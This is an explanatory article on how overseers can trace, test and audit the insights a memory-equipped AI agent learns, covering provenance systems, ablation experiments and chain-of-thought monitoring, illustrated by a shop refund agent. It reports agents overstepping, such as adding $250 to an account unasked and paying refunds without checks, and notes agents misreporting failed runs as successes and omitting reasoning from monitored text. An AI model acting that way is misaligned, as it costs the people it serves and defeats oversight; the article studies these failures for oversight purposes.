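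The refund insight contains such a guess. In the shop's five-star chats, the agent always refunded at once and skipped the damage check, so the ratings don't show which of the two pleased customers. Customers might have been just as pleased if the agent had first looked up the courier's record, which would have required no effort from them.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls it *memory-induced degradation* when an agent with memory fails a task that it solves without memory. To reduce this, the paper introduces WikiTrace, a memory system that links every insight to the run it came from and lets the agent reread that run before acting.

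### How WikiTrace links an insight to its run

WikiTrace starts from a fixed set of past runs in which the agent had no memory. It saves each trajectory unchanged, including the agent's reasoning at every step and whether the run succeeded. A language model called the compiler then reads one trajectory and its outcome, and writes a *compilation*, a short account of why the run succeeded or failed. For a success, the compilation lists the decisions that seemed necessary, along with the observation that suggests each one was. For a failure, it lists the decisions that probably caused it.

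The compiler extracts at most three insights from the same run. Each insight has its own file, which states what to do, when this applies and when it doesn't, and gives the source run and its result. Links lead from the insight to the compilation and to the trajectory. WikiTrace never merges, edits or deletes an insight, so each one has exactly one source, but the store can contain duplicates and contradictions.

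When a new task arrives, the agent receives all the insights at once, 141 of them in one example from a household game, and a list of the three past runs that most resemble the task. It can search the older files but not change them. The prompt asks the agent to go back to the source run in four situations:

- An insight covers what to do but not exactly how.
- An insight comes from a failed run.
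- Two insights disagree.
- An action has just failed.

The prompt also warns that the compiler's explanation of a failure is often wrong and that only the raw record is certain. The agent may reuse a fact from an old run, such as a command's format, if it can check it against the current task, but it must not replay the old run's steps.

In one Minecraft crafting task, an insight from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another insight recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and crafted the item. When it had the same insights but no access to the runs, it followed the wrong one and failed.

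### An insight that its own source contradicts

Lee and colleagues also ran ExpeL for comparison, and it produced a false insight. Some tasks in ALFWorld ask the agent to look at an object under a desk lamp, which requires the agent to be holding the object. According to ExpeL's insight, such a task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is at the lamp's location, either on the surface or in the agent's hand. In the test, the agent had to look at a vase that stood on the desk by the lamp. It switched on the lamp, decided that it had finished and stopped, so it failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory.

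One of the runs behind the insight contradicts it. The object in that run was a pencil, and the lamp was on beside it from turn 4. If the insight were true, the game would have ended then, but it ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil. ExpeL wrote the insight from several successful runs and added the wording about the surface after a batch that included this one. The model therefore had the contrary evidence in its input when it made the edit.

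An overseer could settle the lamp question by reading five turns of one run. The refund insight is harder to check because its source chats contain no such contradiction. Each chat records a complaint, a quick refund and a five-star rating, so an agent that accepts "success" at face value would find the insight confirmed every time. A source link is only a "derive" edge in the provenance graph, so it doesn't establish that the source supports the insight.

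### What went wrong in 355 failures

To find out how memory harms performance, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The failures came from five memory methods, including *Insights Only*, which supplies WikiTrace's insights without the source runs or the instruction to consult them. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one on the same task, found the turn where they diverged, and assigned the failure one of five causes. The examples in the table come from runs with ExpeL and ReasoningBank.

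| Cause, according to the judging model | All methods (355) | Insights Only (62) | WikiTrace (46) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insight was false | 70 | 15 | 7 | The lamp insight |
| The insight was sound but didn't cover this task | 41 | 11 | 6 | An insight about answering requests for information led the agent to text a man who had asked only for an order and a payment request |
| The agent misread a sound insight | 45 | 2 | 6 | From a one-time limit on changing the items in an order, the agent concluded that it could change the address repeatedly |
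| The agent followed a sound insight but missed a better one | 28 | 10 | 9 | The agent fetched one page of contacts and missed the sixth friend, although another insight covered reading every page |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 | The agent added $250 to a payment account, which nobody had asked for |

The first four rows account for 184 of the 355 failures across all five methods, or 52 per cent. Rereading the source run can expose a false insight or one applied outside its scope. These two kinds of failure make up 111 of the 355, or 31 per cent, and they fell from 26 with Insights Only to 13 with WikiTrace. Misreadings rose from two to six. These counts are too small to conclude that the links caused misreadings, but they are no evidence that the links prevent them.

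### Gain and Regression

An average score can hide this kind of harm, so Lee and colleagues measure two rates. *Gain* is the rate at which memory turns failures into successes, and *Regression* is the rate at which it turns successes into failures:

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0) \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

$B_i$ is the agent's majority result over three attempts at task $i$ without memory, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. $M_{i,t}$ is its result on the same task with memory in attempt $t$. The vertical bar means "given that", so Gain covers only tasks the agent usually failed without memory, and Regression covers only tasks it usually solved.

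Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory. With memory, it has a Gain of 50 per cent, so it solves 10 of the 20 tasks it used to fail. It also has a Regression of 10 per cent, so it fails 8 of the 80 it used to solve. The new total is 80 + 10 − 8 = 82. A Gain of 10 per cent with no Regression would also give 82, so a manager who saw only the totals would not know that the agent had started failing eight tasks.

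Regression matters more the better the agent already is. If an agent already solves 80 of 100 tasks, each percentage point of Regression loses 0.8 tasks and each point of Gain adds 0.2, so memory helps only if Gain is more than four times Regression.

However, memory doesn't cause every new failure, because an agent's results vary when it repeats a task. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the tasks it usually solved. If the agent in the example varied as much, chance could account for nearly all of its eight new failures. Jayaram and colleagues found similar instability at IBM, where about 32 of 168 tasks changed result between identical runs, though the total number solved barely changed. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the agent fails such tasks when rerun without memory before blaming an insight for a failure.

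### Results with and without the source runs

WikiTrace averaged 90.2 over eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for Insights Only and 79.5 for the agent without memory. Its Regression was 4.5 per cent, against 6.5 per cent for Insights Only and 9.7 per cent for a plain rerun. On balance, either kind of memory made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do, though only WikiTrace's confidence interval lay entirely below the rerun's. WikiTrace's Gain was 35 percentage points above the rerun's, against 27 for Insights Only. The extra reading raised the cost per task by 17 per cent.

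ReasoningBank and ExpeL averaged 81.7 and 80.3, but Lee and colleagues had to adapt both to their test, for instance by leaving out ExpeL's retries. The comparison with Insights Only is fairer, but about half of WikiTrace's 3.2-point lead comes from the two sets of Minecraft tasks, where scores varied widely between trials. The set closest to the shop's work is a retail customer-service test with 76 tasks, on which the agent scored 86.8 without memory, 85.1 with Insights Only and 88.2 with WikiTrace. These differences are about as large as the variation between trials, so they are weak evidence that source links would help a refund agent.

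Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement over Insights Only to the source runs, but this is probably only part of the explanation. In the three text-based game benchmarks, WikiTrace also beat Insights Only in runs where the agent never opened a source, by between 0.6 and 12.4 points depending on the group of tasks. In those runs, the agent reported using 19 to 28 per cent fewer insights. It may have become more selective because its prompt included a warning that insights can be wrong, or because it could see from labels which ones came from failed runs. Separating these effects would require testing a version with the warnings and labels but without the source runs. If the warnings account for much of the improvement, a company could get some of the benefit without storing any trajectories, but an overseer would then have none to check.

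The evidence that the source runs helped is stronger for cases where the agent was in difficulty. It opened a source run in 22 per cent of attempts at easy tasks and 44 per cent of attempts at hard ones. When it opened one after hitting a problem or doubting an insight, it beat Insights Only by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. However, the agent chose when to look, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The judging models agreed fairly well on why the agent had opened a source run, but only moderately on what effect this had.

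The same caution applies to the 52 per cent figure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the causes they report come from the agent's stated reasoning and are not necessarily what produced the result. Only a rerun with the insight removed or changed could show what produced it.

### When a person has to read the evidence

In WikiTrace, the reader was the agent. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a person with the same links would catch more false insights, or how long it would take. A person can't reread every trajectory and would probably rely on the compilations, which is where the compiler's guesses are.

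A reviewer with limited time could begin with insights from failed runs. On two of the benchmarks, Insights Only had its highest Regression (9.3 and 9.4 per cent) when all its insights came from failures. Access to the sources reduced these rates to 7.1 and 8.9 per cent. Insights from failures are still worth keeping, because both methods scored higher with them alone than with insights from successes alone, and highest with the two kinds together.

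The memory in these tests was also fixed. Every insight came from a run without memory, and the benchmark supplied the true result. An agent that learns during use, however, writes new insights from runs in which it was already following old ones. The shop's insight 131, which extends quick refunds to £40, came from run 48213, a pleasant five-star chat. Insight 112 was in the agent's input when it skipped the check in that chat, so an overseer who stopped at run 48213 would miss where the idea came from. To trace it further, the overseer needs the log's list of insights retrieved for that run, and then the runs that each of those insights came from.

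WikiTrace also puts every insight into the prompt, which works with 141 insights. A shop with thousands of chats a week could produce thousands of new insights weekly, even at one per chat, so it would have to select or merge them.

### Counting how often an insight recurs

IBM's pipeline tracks the lineage of each merged insight with a *support count*, the number of lessons that went into it. The counts for all insights must add up to the number of original lessons.

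A high count shows that a situation keeps coming up, but it is weaker evidence that the advice is right. IBM's faulty insight about pages of results had high support because the agent had drawn the same conclusion in many runs. The runs were separate, but the same model carried them all out and wrote the lessons from them. If that model is wrong about the software, it can repeat the mistake in every lesson, raising the count each time. Jayaram and colleagues say the most important part missing from their system is a signal of correctness or recency, and they would not run such a memory unattended without one.

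Support counts are also a poor guide to which insights an overseer can skip. With its first merging prompt, IBM requested a small set of highly relevant rules and got twelve, which read well. They raised task completion on the AppWorld benchmark by 2.9 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.2. The 47 insights with a count of two or more raised it by 5.9 points, and all 191 raised it by 9.5. Much of the benefit seems to come from insights that rest on a single run, and for those the count only gives a reviewer a reason to open the run.

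### Attributing a result to a decision

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier IBM system that tries to explain a result before writing advice. After a failure, a language model works backwards through the agent's reasoning. It looks for the *immediate cause*, which directly triggered the failure, the *proximate cause*, a recent decision that made it possible, and the *root cause*, where the chain began. If an online checkout fails at step 15, for example, the immediate cause might be a missing payment method, the proximate cause the decision to check out without looking for one, and the root cause an assumption at step 3 that the account was ready to use.

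The model does the same for recoveries and for successes that took too many steps. Each stored insight includes the identifier of its source run and a description of the outcome. The system can also divide a run into parts, such as logging in or fetching data, and record which steps each part covered. An overseer can then read a few steps instead of the whole trajectory.

Fang and colleagues report gains of up to 14.3 percentage points on one of AppWorld's measures. These gains don't show that the model identified the right causes, because useful advice can follow from a wrong diagnosis. Like a WikiTrace compilation, the attribution is a model's interpretation of one run, and its orderly format may make it look more certain than it is. The risk is greater when no independent outcome is available, because the system then infers success or failure from the agent's own reflections. If those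 reflections wrongly describe the run as a success, the agent can supply both the result and its explanation.

### Marking what the agent observed and what it inferred

A simpler safeguard is to label items by how the agent came to hold them. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a store that separates raw material from what is distilled from it, and sourced facts from inferred experience that may later change. In the shop's memory store, "the customer gave five stars" would be labelled an observation and "customers like refunds without a check" an inference. If the agent later raised the limit from £20 to £40, the new insight should be labelled a revision and linked to the previous version. A reviewer could then start with the inferences and revisions, which contain most of the guesswork.

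*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, requires each derived item to cite at least one piece of raw evidence, such as a trajectory, a command's output or a person's feedback. If an item lacks enough evidence, the system marks it for review and, when this check is switched on, doesn't retrieve it. The system can also block an outdated item without deleting the evidence behind it. The rate of harmful memories was zero under every condition in the reported tests, so the tests can't show whether the rule prevents harm. The refund insight would pass the check, since it can cite many five-star chats.

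### What merging and rewriting do to the trail

Merging makes a store shorter and easier to search, but it can destroy the record of where an insight came from. One version of IBM's merging code rebuilt each insight's record from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else, including the support count and a label that another team relied on. The code also counted a lesson twice whenever the model listed it twice in one merge, which an automated code reviewer noticed before any person did. IBM's team now compares total support before and after each merge, and carries over unchanged any lesson the model leaves out.

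A merged insight is harder to check, even when the system records which runs it came from. Fang and colleagues' system keeps the identifiers of all the runs behind a merged insight, but when it combines advice from several runs into one procedure, this list doesn't show which run supports which step. When two insights conflict, the system favors the one from a successful run over the one from a failed run, which is sensible if the runs are labeled correctly. In the shop, a chat in which the agent correctly refused a dishonest claim might get one star, and the system would then favor a conflicting insight from a five-star chat in which the agent gave a refund.

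Tracing individual sentences would solve part of the problem. *LMLineage* (2026) describes software that estimates how much of each sentence an agent writes came from the user, a tool or the model itself. In one demonstration, the software traced several sentences of a draft memory to the agent's standing instructions, which didn't need storing because they are in every prompt. The evidence so far comes from demonstrations, and a quantitative evaluation of cleaning memories this way is still under way.

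*Remembering Through Change* (2026) sets out conditions under which sources survive repeated editing. For an item $z$ that changes over time, it defines the recorded sources as

$$\mathrm{Src}(z) = \{\rho(f_1), \ldots, \rho(f_m)\}$$

where $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the facts that the item's successive states cite, and $\rho(f)$ is the original observation from which fact $f$ came. An overseer can recover all of these sources if every state cites a recorded fact, every fact names its source, and the archive still holds that source. The proof goes step by step: an empty memory meets the conditions, and each permitted addition or replacement preserves them. The result guarantees access to the evidence, not the truth of any summary. It also stops applying if the company deletes old trajectories, which the EU's six-month minimum for logs would generally allow.

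An edited insight also needs a new record of how well it works. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) give each insight a version number and test proposed repairs on earlier tasks. Once a repair passes, the system starts an empty record of effects for the new version, because results with the old wording don't show that the new wording is reliable. It keeps the list of earlier validated corrections so that later edits don't undo them. In one of their tests, insights with rewritten text made up 5.8 per cent of the store but 25.3 per cent of all uses. The second figure includes uses before the rewrite, so rewriting may not be why these insights were used so often. But an overseer who keeps only the original versions would lack the current text of some of the agent's most-used insights.

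Researchers rarely test whether these trails lead to the right evidence. Neither of the two agent memory benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' catalogue checks whether a stored item can be traced to its source or is consistent with newer evidence. A memory system can therefore score well on both even if nobody can find out where its insights came from.

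## Testing whether the agent acts on its insights

An insight can be true and well sourced and still have no effect on what the agent does. Testing whether it has an effect means changing it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on four published systems. Under their definition of experience faithfulness, an agent has used the experience in its input faithfully if altering that experience significantly changes its behaviour.

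Faithfulness in this sense matters because it determines whether an overseer can learn anything about the agent's future behaviour by reading the insight store. It is not a virtue, since an agent that follows a false insight exactly is completely faithful to it.

### Four systems and seven alterations

The four systems differ in what they give the model, and between them they cover nine sets of tasks.

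| System | What the model receives | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Insights and successful trajectories, both fixed before the test | HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles), ALFWorld (household chores in a text game), WebShop (a simulated online shop) |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | A short memory of heuristics, partial solutions and code, plus the three most similar past questions with the agent's answers | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzles), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), part of MMLU-Pro (physics and engineering) |
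| ReasoningBank | The three most relevant insights and no trajectories | WebArena (simulated websites) |
| G-Memory | Insights and two kinds of trajectory, some curated by people and some from the agents' own runs, shared by a team of agents | FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), ALFWorld |

The set-up lists ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open-weight Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. All ten came out in 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

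For each system, Zhao, Wang and colleagues altered one kind of experience and left the rest of the prompt alone.

| Experience | Alteration | What the model receives instead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Empty | The heading that announces past trajectories, with nothing under it |
| Raw | Shuffle | The same trajectories with their steps in random order |
| Raw | Irrelevant | Trajectories from unrelated tasks |
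| Condensed | Empty | The heading that announces insights, with nothing under it |
| Condensed | Corrupt | The same insights with some key words damaged |
| Condensed | Irrelevant | General remarks, such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" |
| Condensed | Filler | Strings of symbols, such as "$$$ ###" |

They also ran versions with the whole section removed, including its heading. They did not shuffle the insights, because their order does not matter.

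Judging by the examples in the appendix, the alterations to trajectories were harsher than those to insights. In the "irrelevant" trajectory, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, and the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". A model that imitates this will do badly, whereas a remark about literary genres is harmless. The "corrupt" insights are described as having inverted causal relations and replaced verbs, but the example is milder. Error tags replace or interrupt a few words, and the text still advises the agent to look up exact names so that it doesn't confuse similar people. An agent could follow that advice and score the same as before. "Irrelevant" and "filler" insights are therefore better tests of whether the content of an insight matters.

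### Strong effects from trajectories, weak effects from insights

The most detailed numbers come from G-Memory with the largest Qwen3 model. The unaltered system completed 78.4 per cent of ALFWorld's 134 tasks. When trajectories from unrelated tasks replaced the human-written ones, the rate fell to 47.8 per cent. When symbols replaced the insights, the rate was 77.6 per cent, one task fewer than the unaltered system completed.

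This contrast overstates the case, because the agents had not learned the human-written trajectories for themselves. Those trajectories also show the model what a well-formed command looks like in this game, which an insight seldom does. Emptying the section with the agents' *own* trajectories lowered performance by 6.8 points, or nine tasks. That is still more than one task, but the difference is much smaller.

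When ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet ran on GPT-4o, removing or replacing trajectories lowered their scores substantially on most tasks, while altering the insights made little difference. The exceptions were GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, where both kinds of change had about the same effect. ExpeL showed the same gap with six Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights. The larger models solved more tasks but did not depend noticeably more on their insights.

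Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who developed ExpeL, had found a smaller difference between insights and trajectories when they gave the agent only one or the other. Insights did better on HotpotQA (36 against 31 per cent), trajectories did better on ALFWorld (55 against 50), and the two were almost level on WebShop (37 and 38). However, they removed whole components and did not alter their content, so their test can't show whether the agent was responding to the advice or merely to the presence of some text.

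### When insights are the only experience

An agent might overlook insights because its prompt also contains trajectories. ReasoningBank can be used to check this, since it provides insights without trajectories. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four parts of WebArena: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and a map service. Removing the insights lowered the success rate on all four. This agrees with the gain from insights that Ouyang and colleagues had measured with the same model.

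But when the team kept the section and corrupted the insights, made them irrelevant, or turned them into symbols, success rates barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. Qwen3 models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights behaved similarly.

The result with symbols is the most surprising. Drug trials compare a medicine with a dummy pill because patients can improve just from being treated. If a company reports that its agent does better with an insight store than without one, its comparison has no equivalent of the dummy pill. The insights may seem to explain the improvement when something else produced it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the presence of a block of text, or its style, may account for part of the gain, but they don't show how. Perhaps a heading that describes the text as relevant experience makes the model keep trying for longer.

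### Measuring influence inside the model

Since anyone can download the Qwen3 models' weights, the team could also apply a white-box method. They chose *integrated gradients*, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. In its standard form, it starts from a neutral baseline, such as an input of zeros, and moves gradually to the real input, adding up the output's sensitivity along the way:

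$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$x_i$ is one number in the real input and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline. $F$ is the output of interest, such as the probability that the shop's agent issues a refund. $\alpha$ goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The fraction is the gradient, which is how fast $F$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly.

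The gradients are added up along the whole path because a gradient measured only at the end can mislead. Suppose three insights all recommend a quick refund and the model already gives that action a probability near 1. Slightly changing any one insight barely changes that probability, so each has a gradient near zero, although together they produced the decision.

The version in the paper leaves out the path. It multiplies each attention weight, which governs how much the model draws on one token while processing another, by the size of its gradient:

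$$\mathrm{IG}_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{\top} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

$A_{h,l}$ is the table of attention weights in one component (head $h$) of layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error on the actual output, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Averaging over the tokens in one part of the prompt gives that part's score. According to the appendix, even this needed too much memory for long prompts, so the team used a simpler substitute:

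$$g_s = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{i \in T_s}\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

Here $T_s$ is the set of tokens in part $s$ of the prompt, and $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the model. The double bars denote the gradient's overall size. The team cites earlier work in which this measure correlated strongly with the attention-based one.

They divided ExpeL's prompts into the system instruction, the insights, the past trajectories and the record of the current run. On ALFWorld, the insights scored low in every layer, whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Past trajectories had a moderate, steady score. The current run's score rose sharply in the later layers, where it dominated. They draw no separate conclusion about the system instruction.

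These scores are only weak evidence that the model mostly neglects insights. The team computed them just before the agent's final action. An insight might have shaped the plan in the first step, and by the last step its effect would be part of the current run's record. For example, if the shop's agent decides at the start to skip the photo, that decision is already in the record when it pays. Averaging also dilutes the score of an insight in which only a phrase matters. Emptying the insight section raised its score in the early and middle layers, perhaps because only the heading was left to average over. Whatever the cause, the rise means that a high score doesn't establish that a model is using any advice.

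### Why an agent might neglect its insights

Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose three causes: the insights are too vague or fit the task badly, the model gives more weight to nearby text than to retrieved text, and some tasks don't require any experience. The gradient scores are their evidence for the second cause.

To study the first cause, they examined tasks that ReasoningBank's agent solved without insights but failed with them. They sorted the failures into three types. In *distraction*, an insight leads the agent towards a task the user didn't set. In *reliance on incorrect priors*, the agent relies on an insight about how a page works without checking the page. In *premature inference*, the agent assumes that something must exist or work, and stops early. Each cell gives the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, in that order.

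| Part of WebArena | Distraction | Reliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 45.2 / 79.2 / 74.3 | 32.3 / 8.3 / 11.4 | 22.6 / 12.5 / 14.3 |
| Shop administration | 40.9 / 75.0 / 86.7 | 27.3 / 12.5 / 6.7 | 31.8 / 12.5 / 6.7 |
| Forum | 26.7 / 61.9 / 60.9 | 33.3 / 9.5 / 0 | 40.0 / 28.6 / 39.1 |
| Map | 18.8 / 74.1 / 72.7 | 31.3 / 11.1 / 9.1 | 50.0 / 14.8 / 18.2 |

Distraction is the main problem for both Qwen3 models, while Gemini's failures are more mixed. However, the groups may be small. For example, Gemini's percentages for the map tasks would fit 3, 5 and 8 failures out of 16.

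Each row also adds up to about 100 per cent, which leaves no share for failures unrelated to the insights. Some such failures must have occurred, because agents' results vary between identical runs. Lee and colleagues did allow for them when they sorted similar failures.

In one of the examples of distraction, the language model that labelled the outcomes appears to have passed a wrong answer. A customer asks how much money to expect back, shipping included, for an order cancelled in 2022. With insights, the agent follows advice not to open an order's details if the total is visible. It reports $2,126.32 for an order dated October 2022 and is marked as failing. Without insights, it opens a different order, reports $365.42 and passes. But another example in the same appendix dates that second order to 17 May 2023, so nobody can have cancelled it in 2022. The agent with insights at least found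 an order from the right year. One bad label is little evidence about the others, but a company that used this one would have blamed the insight for a failure it may not have caused.

The third cause has the most direct test. With its experience unaltered, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B scored 62 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 48 per cent on MuSiQue, two further sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts. Across all seven alterations, its scores stayed between 63 and 65 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and between 43 and 47 on MuSiQue. With Qwen3-14B, the MuSiQue score rose from 37 to 44 when the insights were corrupted, probably by chance, since a seven-point difference between two runs of 100 questions is not unusual. The model seems to answer these questions from what it learned in training, so neither kind of experience makes much difference. An overseer who tested the agent only on such questions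 would conclude that its insights had no effect, which could be false for other tasks.

To make insights more useful, Zhao, Wang and colleagues recommend writing them more specifically and supplying them only when the task calls for them. Supplying them selectively would also help an overseer, because the log would contain fewer insights that the model had no use for.

### Unchanged scores and changed behaviour

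The definition of experience faithfulness refers to behaviour, but the experiments mostly measure success rates. An agent can change its behaviour considerably and keep the same success rate.

This can happen when two courses of action lead to the same result. Suppose all the customers in a test really received broken mugs. With the refund insight, the shop's agent pays at once. Without it, the agent asks for a photo, receives one and then pays. Both versions score 100 per cent, but only the version with the insight would pay a customer who had invented the damage.

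Gain and Regression can also cancel out, so the total can stay the same even when the insights decided the outcome of many tasks. If the classification of failures in the table above is even partly right, the agent did act on its insights in some of those cases and failed the task as a result.

In WikiTrace, which includes versions of two systems from the faithfulness study, the judging model traced about half of a set of failures to an insight or other stored item that the agent had followed. Lee and colleagues report 49 of 101 such failures with ExpeL and 37 of 78 with ReasoningBank. The choice of tasks helps to reconcile these figures with the faithfulness study. The WikiTrace failures all come from tasks that the agent could solve without memory, while the success rates in the faithfulness study cover every task, including the many where an insight made no difference. An agent could disregard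 most of its insights most of the time and still fail some tasks because it followed one.

The tasks differ too. In PlanCraft, the Minecraft crafting test, the agent has to learn how the game's commands behave, which it may not know from training. Insights alone raised GLM-5.3-flash's score on new items from 55.3 to 87.7. A page of symbols seems unlikely to have done the same, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

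Together, the two papers suggest that how much an agent depends on its insights varies with the task and the insight. The general finding that agents often neglect condensed experience is a good reason to doubt that insights explain an agent's behaviour, but the shop's manager can't tell from it whether insight 112 causes the quick refunds.

### An experiment on one insight

The manager can answer that question by rerunning past chats with different versions of the insight. The reruns should use a copy of the system that can't pay out real money.

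1. **Choose the cases.** The log lists the chats in which insight 112 was in the model's input. The manager takes a varied sample, including some claims that turned out to be false.
2. **Hold everything else fixed.** The model version, its settings, the standing instructions and the other insights stay as they were. The agent must not write new insights during the test, or later reruns will start from a different store.
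3. **Simulate the customer.** A recorded chat is no use once the agent asks for a photo that it never asked for originally. Another language model can play the customer, as GPT-4.1 did in Lee and colleagues' retail test.
4. **Run the original version twice.** The differences between these two sets of runs show how much the agent varies without any change.
5. **Run the altered versions.** One removes the insight. A second scrambles it, or replaces it with a harmless sentence of the same length. A third reverses it: "For orders under £20, always ask for a photo before refunding."
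6. **Compare actions as well as scores.** For each run, the manager records whether the agent asked for a photo, what it looked up, how much it paid and whether the shop owed the money.

Removing insight 112 alone could make it look as if the insight has no effect, because the agent could take the same advice from insight 131, which recommends refunds without a photo for orders up to £40. The manager should use the source links and a text search to find every insight that overlaps with 112, and alter them together.

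The combination of results says more than any single one. This table assumes that the differences exceed those between the two original sets.

| What changes the agent's behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing, scrambling and reversing the insight | The advice drives the behaviour |
| Only reversing it | The agent reads the insight, but would have refunded quickly without it |
| Removing it, but not scrambling it | Having some text there matters more than what it says |
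| None of the three | The agent ignores the insight in these cases, or another source gives the same advice |

Reversal is especially important because it puts the insight in conflict with the agent's habits. If the agent keeps skipping the photo when its insight clearly requires it to ask for one, the manager can't rely on correcting insights to control refunds. The shop would need a check in its payment software instead.

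The shop could also run a test on real customers by withholding the insight from a random half of its chats for a month and comparing the two halves. This would measure real outcomes without an artificial customer, but the agent would keep giving refunds in the other half based on an insight that the manager already distrusts.

### How many runs the experiment needs

With too few runs, a real effect looks like chance. For two versions that show some behaviour at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of runs of *each* version is:

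$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constant 7.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the difference is squared. These are invented rates for the shop:

| Measure | With the insight | Without it | Runs of each version |
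|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the photo | 90% | 50% | 17 |
| Agent skips the photo | 90% | 80% | 196 |
| Agent makes the right decision on the refund | 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

For the first row, 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.25) ÷ 0.16 is about 16.7. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, so 25 runs would be safer. They should come from 25 different chats, since repeating one chat 25 times shows only how the agent handles that customer.

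An insight often affects the action it recommends more than it affects the final score, so comparing actions usually takes fewer runs, as well as being more informative. Here, 25 runs could be enough to show that the insight stops the agent from asking for photos, while showing that it leads to worse decisions might take more than a thousand.

By the same arithmetic, the ReasoningBank benefit that Ouyang and colleagues measured, from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent, would take about 560 runs of each version to detect. The largest of the four WebArena parts has 187 tasks. Comparing the two versions task by task would reduce the number needed to about 215, if 19 per cent of tasks changed result between versions, as happened between identical runs at IBM. But if scrambling the insights destroyed only half their benefit, detecting the loss would take around 860 tasks. The four parts together have 584,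 so a single pass through them could miss a moderate loss. Chance is unlikely to explain everything, because the pattern is consistent across several systems and models, but the claim that scrambling hardly matters is safer for large effects than for small ones.

Testing every insight this way in a store of 191, the size of IBM's, would take 9,550 runs, with 25 runs with and 25 without each insight. At a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each insight, about ten would also appear to matter by chance alone. The manager could start with the insights that affect payments, and repeat the test on fresh chats for any that seem to make a difference. The rest would take fewer runs if the manager removed a large group at once and tested its members separately only if the agent's actions changed, though this can miss insights whose effects cancel out.

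## Reading the agent's written reasoning

Testing every insight by rerunning old chats takes thousands of runs. The chain of thought is already in the log, so an overseer can read it with little extra work. For the refund agent, the overseer should read it both when the model writes an insight after a chat and when the agent uses that insight in a later chat.

### Forming an insight and applying it

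Suppose the shop kept the reasoning that led to insight 112. In that reasoning, the model compares the ratings and then writes that it can't tell whether any of the claims were false. This doubt is missing from the finished insight. A reviewer who saw it would have good reason to check some refunds before the insight took effect.

When the agent later refunds the £14.50 mug, it writes much shorter reasoning, saying only that the amount is under the limit, so no photo is needed. The shop's own policy has no such limit, which suggests that the agent used insight 112, but only a rerun without the insight can confirm this.

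The agent is likely to write fuller reasoning when it forms an insight than when it applies one. Forming an insight can mean comparing dozens of chats, which takes many steps, but applying it may only require seeing that £14.50 is less than £20, which a model can do without writing anything down.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers in order. Within one pass, a later layer can't send its result back to an earlier one. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. Suppose a task needs $S$ consecutive steps and the model has $L$ layers, each of which can do at most one step. The number of tokens $n$ that it has to write is then at least

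$$n \ge \frac{S}{L}$$

A model with 80 layers needs at least 50 tokens for a task of 4,000 steps, but needs no tokens before the answer for a task of 60 steps. Real layers don't each do exactly one step, so the formula illustrates the argument but can't predict the length of an actual chain of thought.

Much of the case for reading an agent's written reasoning is that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues as evidence for this. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is the best-known statement of the case, and its subtitle calls the opportunity "new and fragile". It is fragile because developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training or by building models that do more of their reasoning internally.

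The argument has a gap even if neither of these things happens. A model has to write down the working that a task requires, but not why it favoured one approach. When the refund agent compares fifty chats, it might need to note its counts, but it could still leave out that it never considered looking up the courier's record.

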